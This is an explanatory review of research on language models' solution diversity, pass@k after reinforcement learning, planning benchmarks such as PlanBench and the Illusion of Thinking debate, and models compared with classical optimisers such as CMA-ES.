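Shuffling the presentation of the six-solution puzzles raised Qwen's breadth from 41% to 77%, equivalent to using 4.6 solutions equally often instead of 2.5. Its validity fell only slightly, from 98.4% to 97.0%.

Asking a model for a random choice probably fails because it leaves the puzzle's order unchanged, so a model that reports the first solution it reaches will reach the same one each time. Shuffling the puzzle changes which solution comes first, and software can do this and translate the answers back. It made the grid-puzzle answers only 2–6% longer, while supplying a search order made them 14–72% longer. Nobody has shown that shuffling works as well on open-ended tasks such as writing code, where the order of the options is harder to identify.

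### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Developers improve models' reasoning partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

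Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves the problem with probability *p* per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it, researchers draw more than *k* samples, count the correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* includes a correct one. A model's score on a benchmark is the average pass@k over all the benchmark's problems.

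Training can raise a model's score for one attempt and lower its score for many attempts. Suppose the base model, meaning the model before this training, solves each of two problems 2% of the time. The trained model solves Problem A 90% of the time and never solves Problem B.

| Model and number of attempts | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 attempt | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Trained, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
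| Base, 100 attempts | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Trained, 100 attempts | almost 100% | 0% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks only once, but it no longer solves Problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report this kind of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A gap remained even at a temperature that made the trained model's output as varied as the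 base model's, so reduced randomness does not fully explain the loss.

A model given many attempts may reach some correct answers by lucky guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. It proposes a stricter score, CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if another model approves the reasoning. But Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* that the judging model misses errors. It approved 90% of correct solutions, and 92% of the same solutions after the researchers altered a number partway through. The objection about guessing may still be right, but this score is weak evidence for it. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand and usually found at least one sound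 solution from the base model. They also found the crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Whether the crossover matters depends on what counts as solving a problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a score that counts a problem as solved only if a minimum share of the model's answers are correct. If that minimum were 50%, the trained model in the example would solve one problem and the base model none. Pass@k cannot distinguish a lost solution from a very rare one. If the trained model could solve Problem B once in a thousand attempts, a test with 100 attempts would miss it about nine times out of ten.

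Training can also reduce the number of different solutions a model gives to a single problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built ModeBench, a benchmark that checks whether an answer is correct and which solution it contains. Its tasks include colouring graphs, writing Python expressions and planning meals. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three methods on five kinds of task, and the diversity of its solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. That number fell to as few as 22 after training with one of the methods.

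d'Aliberti and colleagues trace the narrowing to a feedback loop. Every correct solution earns the same reward, but the model learns from its own attempts, so a solution that appears more often receives more reinforcement and then appears more often still. Their training used 16 new attempts per problem at a time. A solution that the model gives 1% of the time would appear in only 15% of such batches and receive no reinforcement in the rest.

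d'Aliberti and colleagues broke this loop by storing one example of each solution found during training and having the model practise them all equally, which improved both accuracy and diversity. The additional solutions were useful when the researchers withdrew an option, such as an ingredient or a colour, because models trained this way were usually more likely to have an answer that still worked.

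Training before reinforcement learning can also produce defaults. Hou and Tang tested three successive versions of a smaller OLMo model. Its default solution made up 64% of valid answers after training on worked examples, 70% after training on preferences between answers, and still 70% after reinforcement learning.

### Training aimed at exploration

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with problems the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why for a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If every attempt in the group fails, every reward equals the average, so the method favours no attempt over another. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time would fail every attempt in 72% of groups of 16.

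Cai and colleagues addressed this by adding a few worked solutions from a stronger model for problems at the edge of the trained model's ability. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's reasoning raised the whole pass@k curve. In both cases a stronger model supplied the new reasoning, so these results do not show whether a model can discover it alone.

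Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve this without a stronger model in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*. Their agent writes a short strategy before each action. The training system samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, because random variation in actions often makes no real difference. For example, a phone-operating agent may tap the same button in slightly different places, whereas a different strategy may lead it to a different button. After a failure, the system sometimes gives the agent its old strategy and instructs it to criticise that strategy and write a new one.

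On 606 hard programming problems, the base model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. On a single attempt, the best competing training method averaged 64% and the strategy method averaged 73%. A model that averages 73% must be able to solve at least 73% of the problems, so training with the strategy method let the model solve at least 4% of them, about 24 problems, that the base model never solved in 2,048 attempts. This is strong evidence that training can raise the base model's limit.

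The model had trained extensively on the 606 problems. On unseen programming problems, the strategy method scored 29.2% and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 22.0%, but these scores are for single attempts and do not show whether the limit moved there too. The approach also needs a capable starting model, because one with 600 million weights stayed close to zero with or without it.

Tools may also help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the crossover also occurs in agents that search for information. On questions that required two linked searches, their trained agent did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt, but with 64 attempts it solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved,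 a difference that chance could easily produce. The result is compatible with training expanding what an agent can solve, but it is much weaker evidence than Szot and colleagues'. Training can also make agents explore unfamiliar environments less, but this is separate from how many problems they can solve.

### What repeated answers reveal

After collecting many answers from a model, a user may want to know how many others remain unseen. Good–Turing estimation gives a partial answer by estimating the chance that the next answer will be new. The estimate is the number of answers that occurred exactly once divided by the sample size. If 12 answers in a sample of 200 occurred once, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

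The method works because each answer can be treated as the next draw and checked against the other 199. An answer would be new only if it occurred once in the sample. This is true of 12 of the 200, so about 6% of further draws should bring something new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the statistical term missing mass for the quantity being estimated, the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared.

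The samples must be independent, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes. Answers from separate conversations with the same prompt are independent, but answers to repeated requests in one conversation are not, because earlier answers affect later ones, as they did for OLMo.

Even with independent samples, the 6% describes only the model's output. Some of the unseen answers may be wrong, and the estimate leaves out valid solutions that the model never gives. Suppose a model writes one ordering of AABBCD per request and never begins with D. After several thousand requests, each of the other 150 orderings will have appeared many times. No ordering will have appeared only once, so the estimate will be zero, although the model has missed 30 of the 180 orderings. Comparing the lists of two models won't reveal the missing orderings if both models leave out the same ones.

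d'Aliberti and colleagues found a far larger gap when they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to solve the same problems 512 times each, without tools. On the hardest Python problems in this test, it gave an average of 1.34 different valid solutions, although about 355 existed. Going from 256 to 512 answers added at most 0.07 solutions per problem, which is less than a 0.03% chance of a new one with each answer. A user who watched only for new solutions would have concluded that the search was finished when it had found less than half a percent of them. The exact count depends on what the checker treats as different, but a gap this large cannot be seen from the answers alone.

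Getting additional solutions requires changing the procedure. In ModeBench, for every pair of the seven commercial and open models tested, eight answers split between the two contained more distinct solutions than eight from one model on average, but the gain was at most 0.27 solutions. Raising the temperature made GPT-5.6 Sol's answers more varied but somewhat less accurate, while Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 97% to 21% because most of its answers ran out of tokens.

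Hou and Tang's experiment with added facts also suggests dividing the solution space and asking about each part. For the nurses' roster, a program could request one solution with Ben on Monday, one with Ben on Tuesday and one with Ben on Wednesday. These requests cover every possibility, and two of the three rule out the model's default. However, Hou and Tang always added facts that left exactly one solution, so their results do not show how often a model would correctly report that a part contains none.

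## Plans recalled and plans searched for

Whoever fills in the nurses' roster can start with any day and still end up with the same roster. In a planning problem, each step changes which steps are possible next, so the order of the steps is part of the answer.

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. Planning is a search for such a sequence in a tree whose branches are the actions available in each state. Programs called classical planners do this search. The program VAL checks a plan by stepping through it one action at a time.

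### A plan that reads well and fails

The standard small example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block, and stack it on another block. The hand holds one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on top.

Suppose C sits on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan reads well:

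1. Unstack C from A.
2. Pick up B.
3. Stack B on C.
4. Pick up A.
5. Stack A on B.

The plan fails at step 2 because the hand is still holding C. Putting C down first fixes this. Mistakes in the order of the goals are harder to fix. A solver that clears A and immediately stacks it on B has achieved half of the goal, but it must take A off again before it can move B onto C.

Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five in 501, and twenty in more than 10²⁰. An agent can find a valid plan without searching through these arrangements by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. A correct plan may therefore come from memory of a similar plan, from this simple procedure, or from a search, and it is impossible to tell which from the plan alone.

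### Changing the words

One way to test for recall is to keep a problem's structure and change its vocabulary. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* with 600 Blocksworld problems of three to five blocks from their group's PlanBench benchmark. In the disguised version, "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and an empty hand became "harmony". Another version used random strings.

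In the disguised version of the failed plan above, the solver feasts C from A and then attacks B. The prompt states that both actions require harmony and that feasting ends it, so the mistake is the same. But common sense about hands and blocks no longer helps to catch it. The disguise doesn't affect a classical planner, because it uses only the stated rules. The computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced such disguises into a planning competition in 1998 to check that the planners did not depend on a particular domain.

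GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems, but only one disguised problem and none with random names. Fifty people each tried one ordinary problem, and 39 solved it. The researchers did not give people the disguised version, so how much their performance would drop is unknown. Still, GPT-4's fall from 210 to one is strong evidence that its successes depended on familiar words.

The first reasoning models did much better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave the same problems to OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary ones, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of the ones with random names. The best earlier model had solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and none had reached 5% on the disguised ones. o1-preview still did poorly on larger problems, solving 23.6% of 110 ordinary ones that had 6 to 20 blocks and required at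 least 20 steps.

Since then the gap has nearly closed for the best models tested. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems solved.

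| System | Ordinary words | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 | None |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and had 30 minutes per problem, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was competing with a strong program. But Gemini used far more computing power, and it wrote much longer reasoning traces when the names were random.

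On PlanBench's smaller problems, some models do almost as well when the problems are disguised. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged 97% on four sets of problems, two of them disguised, with a standard deviation of one point between sets. GPT-5-mini was much less consistent, averaging 76.6% with a standard deviation of 23 points.

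Older models are still sensitive to wording. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a quarter of the names at a time in 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, which predates most reasoning models, solved 27 problems with no names replaced, 19 with half replaced and 16 with all replaced.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces show that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. Recognition does not explain its high score, because the disguise lowered its total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

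These results show that the strongest models can plan without relying on familiar words, but they don't show that the models search. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems by putting all the blocks on the table and rebuilding. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes a somewhat more efficient procedure in Gemini 3 Pro, which listed the blocks that had to come off each goal block and dealt with them in turn. Its plans were close to the shortest possible, and its reasoning grew only in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas a search that tried many alternatives would normally grow faster. So Gemini 3 Pro seems to have worked from the structure of the problem, but with a procedure that needs little search.

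### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple, started a public argument about this subject in June 2025. The researchers tested reasoning models on increasingly large instances of four puzzles (the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and a version of Blocksworld). Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles. Near that point, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had room for longer ones. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

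In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. The objections hold for only some of the puzzles.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the main objection is that the answers are too long for the models to write out. A tower of *n* discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move. Twelve discs would then take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, which is more than the models' limit of 64,000. The objection is valid for the larger towers, and the Apple researchers later dropped those with more than 12 discs. But accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, and eight need only about 2,550 tokens.

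Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, since some wrote that they were shortening the list. But the moves in a shortened list would still be correct, and with eight discs the models typically made their first wrong move after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still had trouble from about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four discs, often making legal moves back and forth indefinitely.

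A small, steady error rate can produce a steep collapse even if reasoning doesn't stop working at a certain size. A model that gets 99% of its moves right and never corrects a mistake will finish a five-disc tower 73% of the time and an eight-disc tower 8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when the Apple researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. However, a steady error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before the 50th with twelve.

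Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc tower, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the procedure, which is in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out in text, which is what the Apple researchers had tested. Lawsen's result is more relevant to someone whose agent can run code.

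In **River Crossing**, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original tests counted these cases as failures by the models. The objection to counting them is completely valid, and the Apple researchers removed the impossible cases. But it doesn't explain the failures with three pairs, where a solution exists.

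The objections are weakest for Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap ends of a row. The puzzle always has a solution, and with four checkers of each colour it takes only 24 moves, but models failed at about this size.

For **Blocksworld**, Lawsen notes that the prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case, so the models may have attempted a harder task than necessary. The point is reasonable, but Lawsen did not test how much the wording mattered. The size limit has since risen. Accuracy in the Apple tests was close to zero by 30 blocks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved 34 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Blocksworld problems, which had 5 to 477 blocks.

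### Following a procedure and finding a plan

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search because a known procedure determines every move. The only difficulty is applying the procedure hundreds of times without losing track of the discs. River Crossing can test either search or the ability to follow a procedure accurately, depending on how many people the boat holds.

With a four-person boat, two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the process repeats. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no rule is broken. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved such puzzles reliably and with few tokens. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four and five pairs in a three-person boat, where pairs have to separate and few sequences work. So this model could follow a simple pattern for nearly 200 steps but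 had trouble with much shorter plans that it had to search for.

This distinction also weakens the Apple researchers' finding that giving models the solution algorithm did not help. The algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi dictated each move, but the one for Checker Jumping was a backtracking search, so a model that followed it still had to search and keep track of everything in text. The finding is therefore good evidence that models fail even when they only have to carry out a known solution for the Tower of Hanoi, but not for Checker Jumping.

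A fairer test would give the model the actual strategy for both puzzles, as *LEAD* (2026) does. *LEAD* also requires the model to write down the position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in recording its result.

Corrêa and colleagues' scores show signs of both kinds of difficulty. In Miconic, a lift has to carry passengers to their floors. Serving them one at a time always works, but a plan may take more than a thousand actions. The classical planners solved all 45 of these problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. The length of the plans is the most likely reason for the difference. In Sokoban, a solver has to look ahead because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of these problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

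### Proposing and checking

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group created PlanBench, has long argued that language models are good at proposing plans but need a sound checker, one that never accepts an invalid plan. In the arrangement his group calls LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan, the checker lists the plan's errors, and the model tries again.

On this view, planning requires knowing what actions are available and what they do, and putting them in an order in which none interferes with another. A model trained on much of the web is well placed to supply the knowledge. But many impressive plans for weddings or meals involve little ordering, or their readers are too lenient to notice mistakes in it.

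In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues tested the arrangement on problems that GPT-4 had failed, 50 from each of three domains. VAL pointed out the errors in each plan, and GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to correct them. It eventually solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems, 70% of the Logistics problems (delivering packages by truck and plane) and 10% of the disguised Blocksworld problems.

They also gave GPT-4's plans, right or wrong, to LPG, a planner that repairs a draft step by step. In ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft, 15.8 from an empty plan and about 20 from a random one, so GPT-4's flawed plans were evidently useful. In the disguised version, it needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 from an empty plan, so the drafts saved no steps. A checker or planner can correct a model's proposal, but the proposal helps only if the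 model understands something about the domain.

Kambhampati's group has adjusted its position to account for reasoning models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) treats them as better but still fallible sources of plans, and reports that adding a checker improves their results too. This still seems right for stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems, and a user without a checker could not tell which problems it had failed. Kambhampati's group doubts that a model can check its own plans, because in the group's tests models were no better at verifying plans than at producing them.

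Accepted plans can also serve as training material. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, had the small model Qwen3-14B reason at length about Blocksworld problems in which something had changed partway through a plan. Salas kept 24 plans that VAL accepted and trained the model to produce such plans without reasoning. On 80 new problems, its score without reasoning rose from 1 to 57, while the untrained model scored 30 with reasoning. Repeating the training eight times gave scores between 45 and 70.

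After training, the model used about 1/86 as many tokens as it had with reasoning, so it had gone from an extended search to something close to recall. How much VAL contributed to this is less certain, because in a further comparison, training on plans that VAL had validated did not reliably beat training on plans the model had chosen itself. All the problems had five or six blocks, so the results do not show whether the model could do the same on larger ones.

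### Planning with worked examples

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) argues that models can plan without an external checker if the prompt shows them how to search. Its method, AoT+, gives the model worked examples that include wrong turns and backtracking. It also has the model label each step and, in block-stacking problems, restate where every block is, so that when the model backtracks it can copy the earlier position instead of working it out again.

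A program builds each example by mixing pieces of four failed attempts with one successful attempt, and ends it with the moves that reach the goal. On three other tasks, including the 24 Game, such random examples worked about as well as examples that imitated human intuition.

The table shows the percentage of ordinary Blocksworld problems solved with each method. None of these models was a reasoning model.

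| Model | Step-by-step examples | Search examples | AoT+ | Propose and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 45 | 82 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 43 | 73 | 48 |
| Claude | 43 | 66 | 82 | 19 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 25 | 35 | 77 | 34 |

For three of the four models, search examples alone gave a modest improvement, and AoT+ gave the largest gain. Random examples made little difference elsewhere, so most of that gain probably came from restating the position. These models seem to have needed a reliable record of the current state more than an introduction to backtracking.

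The comparison with propose-and-check is less convincing. Claude scored 43% with step-by-step examples but only 19% with a checker. A sound checker accepts every correct plan, so it cannot by itself lower a model's score. The difference must come from the prompts or another part of the set-up. GPT-4's scores with a checker, 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, are identical to those Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2023, which covered only problems that GPT-4 had already failed. If Sel and colleagues reused those figures, the equivalent score across all the Blocksworld problems would be about 88%, somewhat better than AoT+.

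AoT+ used fewer tokens than propose-and-check, about 2,100 per Blocksworld problem with GPT-4 compared with 6,500. The user also doesn't have to connect a checker, although someone still has to supply solved examples from the same domain. Sel and colleagues' main results are for problems with familiar words, so they do not show whether AoT+ would have helped the same models with disguised problems.

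The two methods also give the user different information. AoT+ solves 82% of problems, but for the other 18% it returns finished plans that look like the correct ones. With a sound checker, every accepted plan is correct and the user knows which problems remain unsolved. A user who can recognise a bad plan, or who would lose little by acting on one, may reasonably do without the checker. Reasoning models have made the worked examples largely unnecessary for problems of this size. o1-preview solved 97.8% without any, but it also gave no sign of which plans were wrong.

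## Exploring with feedback and memory

The planning prompts described in advance what every action would do. An agent in an unfamiliar codebase, website or game often has to learn this by acting, and each result can change what it should try next.

Exploration means trying something uncertain to learn from the result. Exploitation means using whatever looks best so far. An agent with a limited number of attempts has to divide them between the two.

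The standard small example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Suppose machine A has paid 6 times in 10 tries and machine B did not pay on its only try. A player who always chooses the machine with the better record will never play B again. But a machine that pays 80% of the time will fail to pay on its first try one time in five. If the true rates are 60% for A and 80% for B, a player who ignores B will win about 200 fewer times over the next 1,000 tries.

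Early language models did badly on this problem. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems with many different prompts. The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a software-generated summary of how often it had tried each option and with what result. In the others, the models often settled on one option too early or kept choosing almost evenly among the options. These models are now several generations old, but later results also depend heavily on how the harness records past attempts.

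### Fixed weights and a growing record

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, compare language models with classical optimisers, which are programs that look for the best input to a system they cannot see inside. Both work in a loop. They propose a candidate, receive a score and use it to choose the next candidate:

next candidate = q(θ, c)

Here θ is the method's parameters, and c is its context, the record of earlier candidates and scores. A classical optimiser changes θ after every score. In a language-model agent, θ is the model's weights, which stay fixed, so each score only adds to c.

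CMA-ES, a widely used classical optimiser, keeps a bell-shaped cloud of probability over the space. It draws candidates from the cloud and then uses their scores to move the cloud's centre and adjust its size and shape. Bayesian optimisation keeps a prediction and an uncertainty for every point. One version of it chooses the point with the highest value of

prediction + κ × uncertainty

where κ sets the weight on exploration. Suppose one region has a predicted score of 8 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted score of 6 with an uncertainty of 4. With κ = 1 the totals are 9 and 10, so the method tries the less familiar region. With κ = 0 it would only exploit.

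A language model starts with far more prior knowledge than either method, so its first guesses can be good. Redko and colleagues argue that its weakness is that feedback cannot change how it interprets what it reads. The formula alone doesn't prove this is a weakness, because the update rule of CMA-ES is fixed too, and apart from chance, where its cloud sits depends only on the history of attempts. A model that reads the whole history could in principle choose equally well, so only experiments can show whether real models do.

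### Fifty attempts per problem

Redko and colleagues gave three open models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) 50 attempts at each of 296 problems. The prompt gave the permitted range and earlier results but did not identify the function, and the model had to return the next point to try. The table shows averages across the three models.

| Problems | Wins, model–CMA-ES | Spread, model | Spread, CMA-ES |
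|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random functions of two variables | 82–18 | 35.3% | 44.8% |
| 100 physical systems with two unknowns | 40–60 | 21.6% | 71.2% |
| 48 standard test functions of two variables | 26–22 | 26.2% | 37.1% |
| 48 standard test functions of five variables | 13–35 | 19.6% | 41.1% |

Redko and colleagues call the figures in the last two columns coverage, but they measure how far apart the attempts are, not how much of the space a method has examined. To calculate coverage, they draw the smallest circle around the centre of the attempts that contains them all, then divide its area by the area of the space. With five variables, they use a ball instead of a circle. On a square, 21.6% corresponds to a circle whose radius is about a quarter of the side, and 71.2% to one whose radius is about half the side. Four attempts at the corners would score over 100%, even with none inside the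 square.

Each physical problem was to find two hidden numbers that describe a system such as a spring, a pendulum or an electrical signal. The score was the error between the predicted and actual behaviour at 20 moments. The models searched a small area and moved in almost a straight line, while CMA-ES moved around much more and won 60 to 40. Redko and colleagues explain that good answers to these problems are isolated, so a search has to look widely. This explanation suits some systems better than others. For a spring, the error should form a single smooth bowl, which a local search ought to handle well.

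The random functions were much easier for a local search. Redko and colleagues attribute the models' 82–18 lead to the large number of local minima, any of which may be good enough. The design of the problems probably helped too, because the aim was to minimise the absolute value of a formula. Wherever the formula changes from positive to negative, there is a line of perfect solutions, and a search that moves steadily in one direction has a good chance of reaching one.

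To see what the models responded to, the researchers gave them ten random points on a simple bowl-shaped function and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, not the most recent one. Adding "Optimize like Bayesian optimization!" to the prompt made no difference. In their reasoning traces, the models described stepping downhill from the best point. That is sensible on such a function, so this test shows the models' habit but not that it does harm. The five-variable result, where CMA-ES won by 35 to 13, is better evidence of harm.

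More attempts did not help the models catch up. On the five-variable problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost to CMA-ES by 36 to 12 after 50 attempts and by 43 to 5 after 100.

Forcing a model to spread out was not enough either. When Redko and colleagues put the models inside a tree search that favours little-tried branches, the spread on the physical problems rose to 96.3%, but the plain models still won 54 to 46. The tree search used its attempts on new places and rarely improved the good ones, partly because of how the researchers had set it up. A hybrid called Centaur, which lets the language model override CMA-ES's proposals while CMA-ES learns from the results, beat the plain models 67 to 33 on the physical problems.

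The models in these experiments had to choose every point themselves. An agent that can run code could call CMA-ES instead. Models did better on the earlier constraint problems when they similarly handed the search to a solver.

### Feedback in an unfamiliar language

Redko and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps models write fast kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The models wrote some kernels in CUDA, a common language for this purpose, and others in TVM IR, a much rarer one. After each version, a second model call used the test results to recommend a correction or a further speed-up, for up to five rounds.

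From the first round to the fifth, the share of kernels that worked generally rose in CUDA but fell in TVM IR. The contrast was greatest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the harder problems with small inputs, where the share rose from 35% to 56% in CUDA and fell from 77% to 49% in TVM IR.

The TVM IR kernels started out better and got worse. The agent had an advantage in TVM IR because it began with a correct but slow program and received guidance on syntax. Even after the decline, 35% of its TVM IR kernels in this group were correct and faster than the standard compiler's, compared with none of its CUDA kernels. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in more than the language, so they cannot attribute the decline to unfamiliarity alone.

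The decline is also less harmful than it looks. Once a kernel works, the next round tries to speed it up, which can break it. A harness that keeps the best version so far loses nothing when this happens, and some kernels did improve. In most settings, sequential feedback improved more kernels than generating five versions independently and then writing a sixth from the results.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of habit. The best settings for a kernel, such as how it divides the data into blocks, depend on the size of the input. Redko and colleagues asked two models to write kernels for ten input sizes. The models kept choosing the same few settings, even when prompted to take the size into account. In matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. The kernels gave correct results at every size, but the repeated settings made some of them up to 1.76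 times slower than they could have been.

The classical program MetaSchedule does not do this. It tries variations, measures their speed and updates a model of which ones run fast. On problems of the usual size, it performed about as well as the language models. On unusually small ones, it produced the faster kernel in 65–71% of cases.

### When local search is the right choice

Staying close to the best result so far is often a good strategy. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 language models in an evolutionary search. In this kind of search, software keeps a pool of candidates and the model produces new ones from the best. The tasks included planning a route through 30 or 60 cities, finding an equation that fits data, and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each run lasted 30 generations of ten candidates, and the study produced 72,000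 candidates in total.

Models that started out equally good could end with very different results. On the 60-city route, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B were about equally good without the search. During the search, Gemini improved its routes steadily within an ever smaller region. Mistral kept producing routes unlike any before, but few of them were shorter.

Across all the runs, the novelty of a model's candidates barely predicted the final result. How often a run set a new record explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's initial ability did. Novelty made a new record more likely only when the search stayed near good solutions.

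Part of this finding is true almost by definition, since a run that often beats its own record will usually end with a good result. So Zhang and colleagues also mixed different models within a run to change how much refining it did, and performance changed as they had predicted. The models are from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation, so the ranking is out of date, but the pattern may well hold for newer models.

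The models in the two studies had different jobs, which may explain why the studies seem to disagree about local search. In Zhang and colleagues' study, every run began with the same pool of valid solutions, and the software kept the good candidates, chose which to build on and removed duplicates. The model only had to improve the solutions it received. In Redko and colleagues' study, the model also had to decide where to search.

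Local search works well when similar candidates have similar scores, many regions contain a good answer, and one good answer is enough. It works badly when the best answer is in a small region and the scores of candidates farther away don't lead the search there. In that case, a search can start again from somewhere else. If 10% of starting points lead to the best answer, one local search finds it 10% of the time, and 22 searches from random starting points find it about 90% of the time. Software should choose the starting points, because a model that picks its own may keep returning to its default solution, as in Hou and Tang's puzzles, and 22 searches may be little better than one.

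Restarting a local search, however many times, does not make it a complete search. It finds local optima but does not show what lies between them, so it is a poor method for finding every defect in a codebase.

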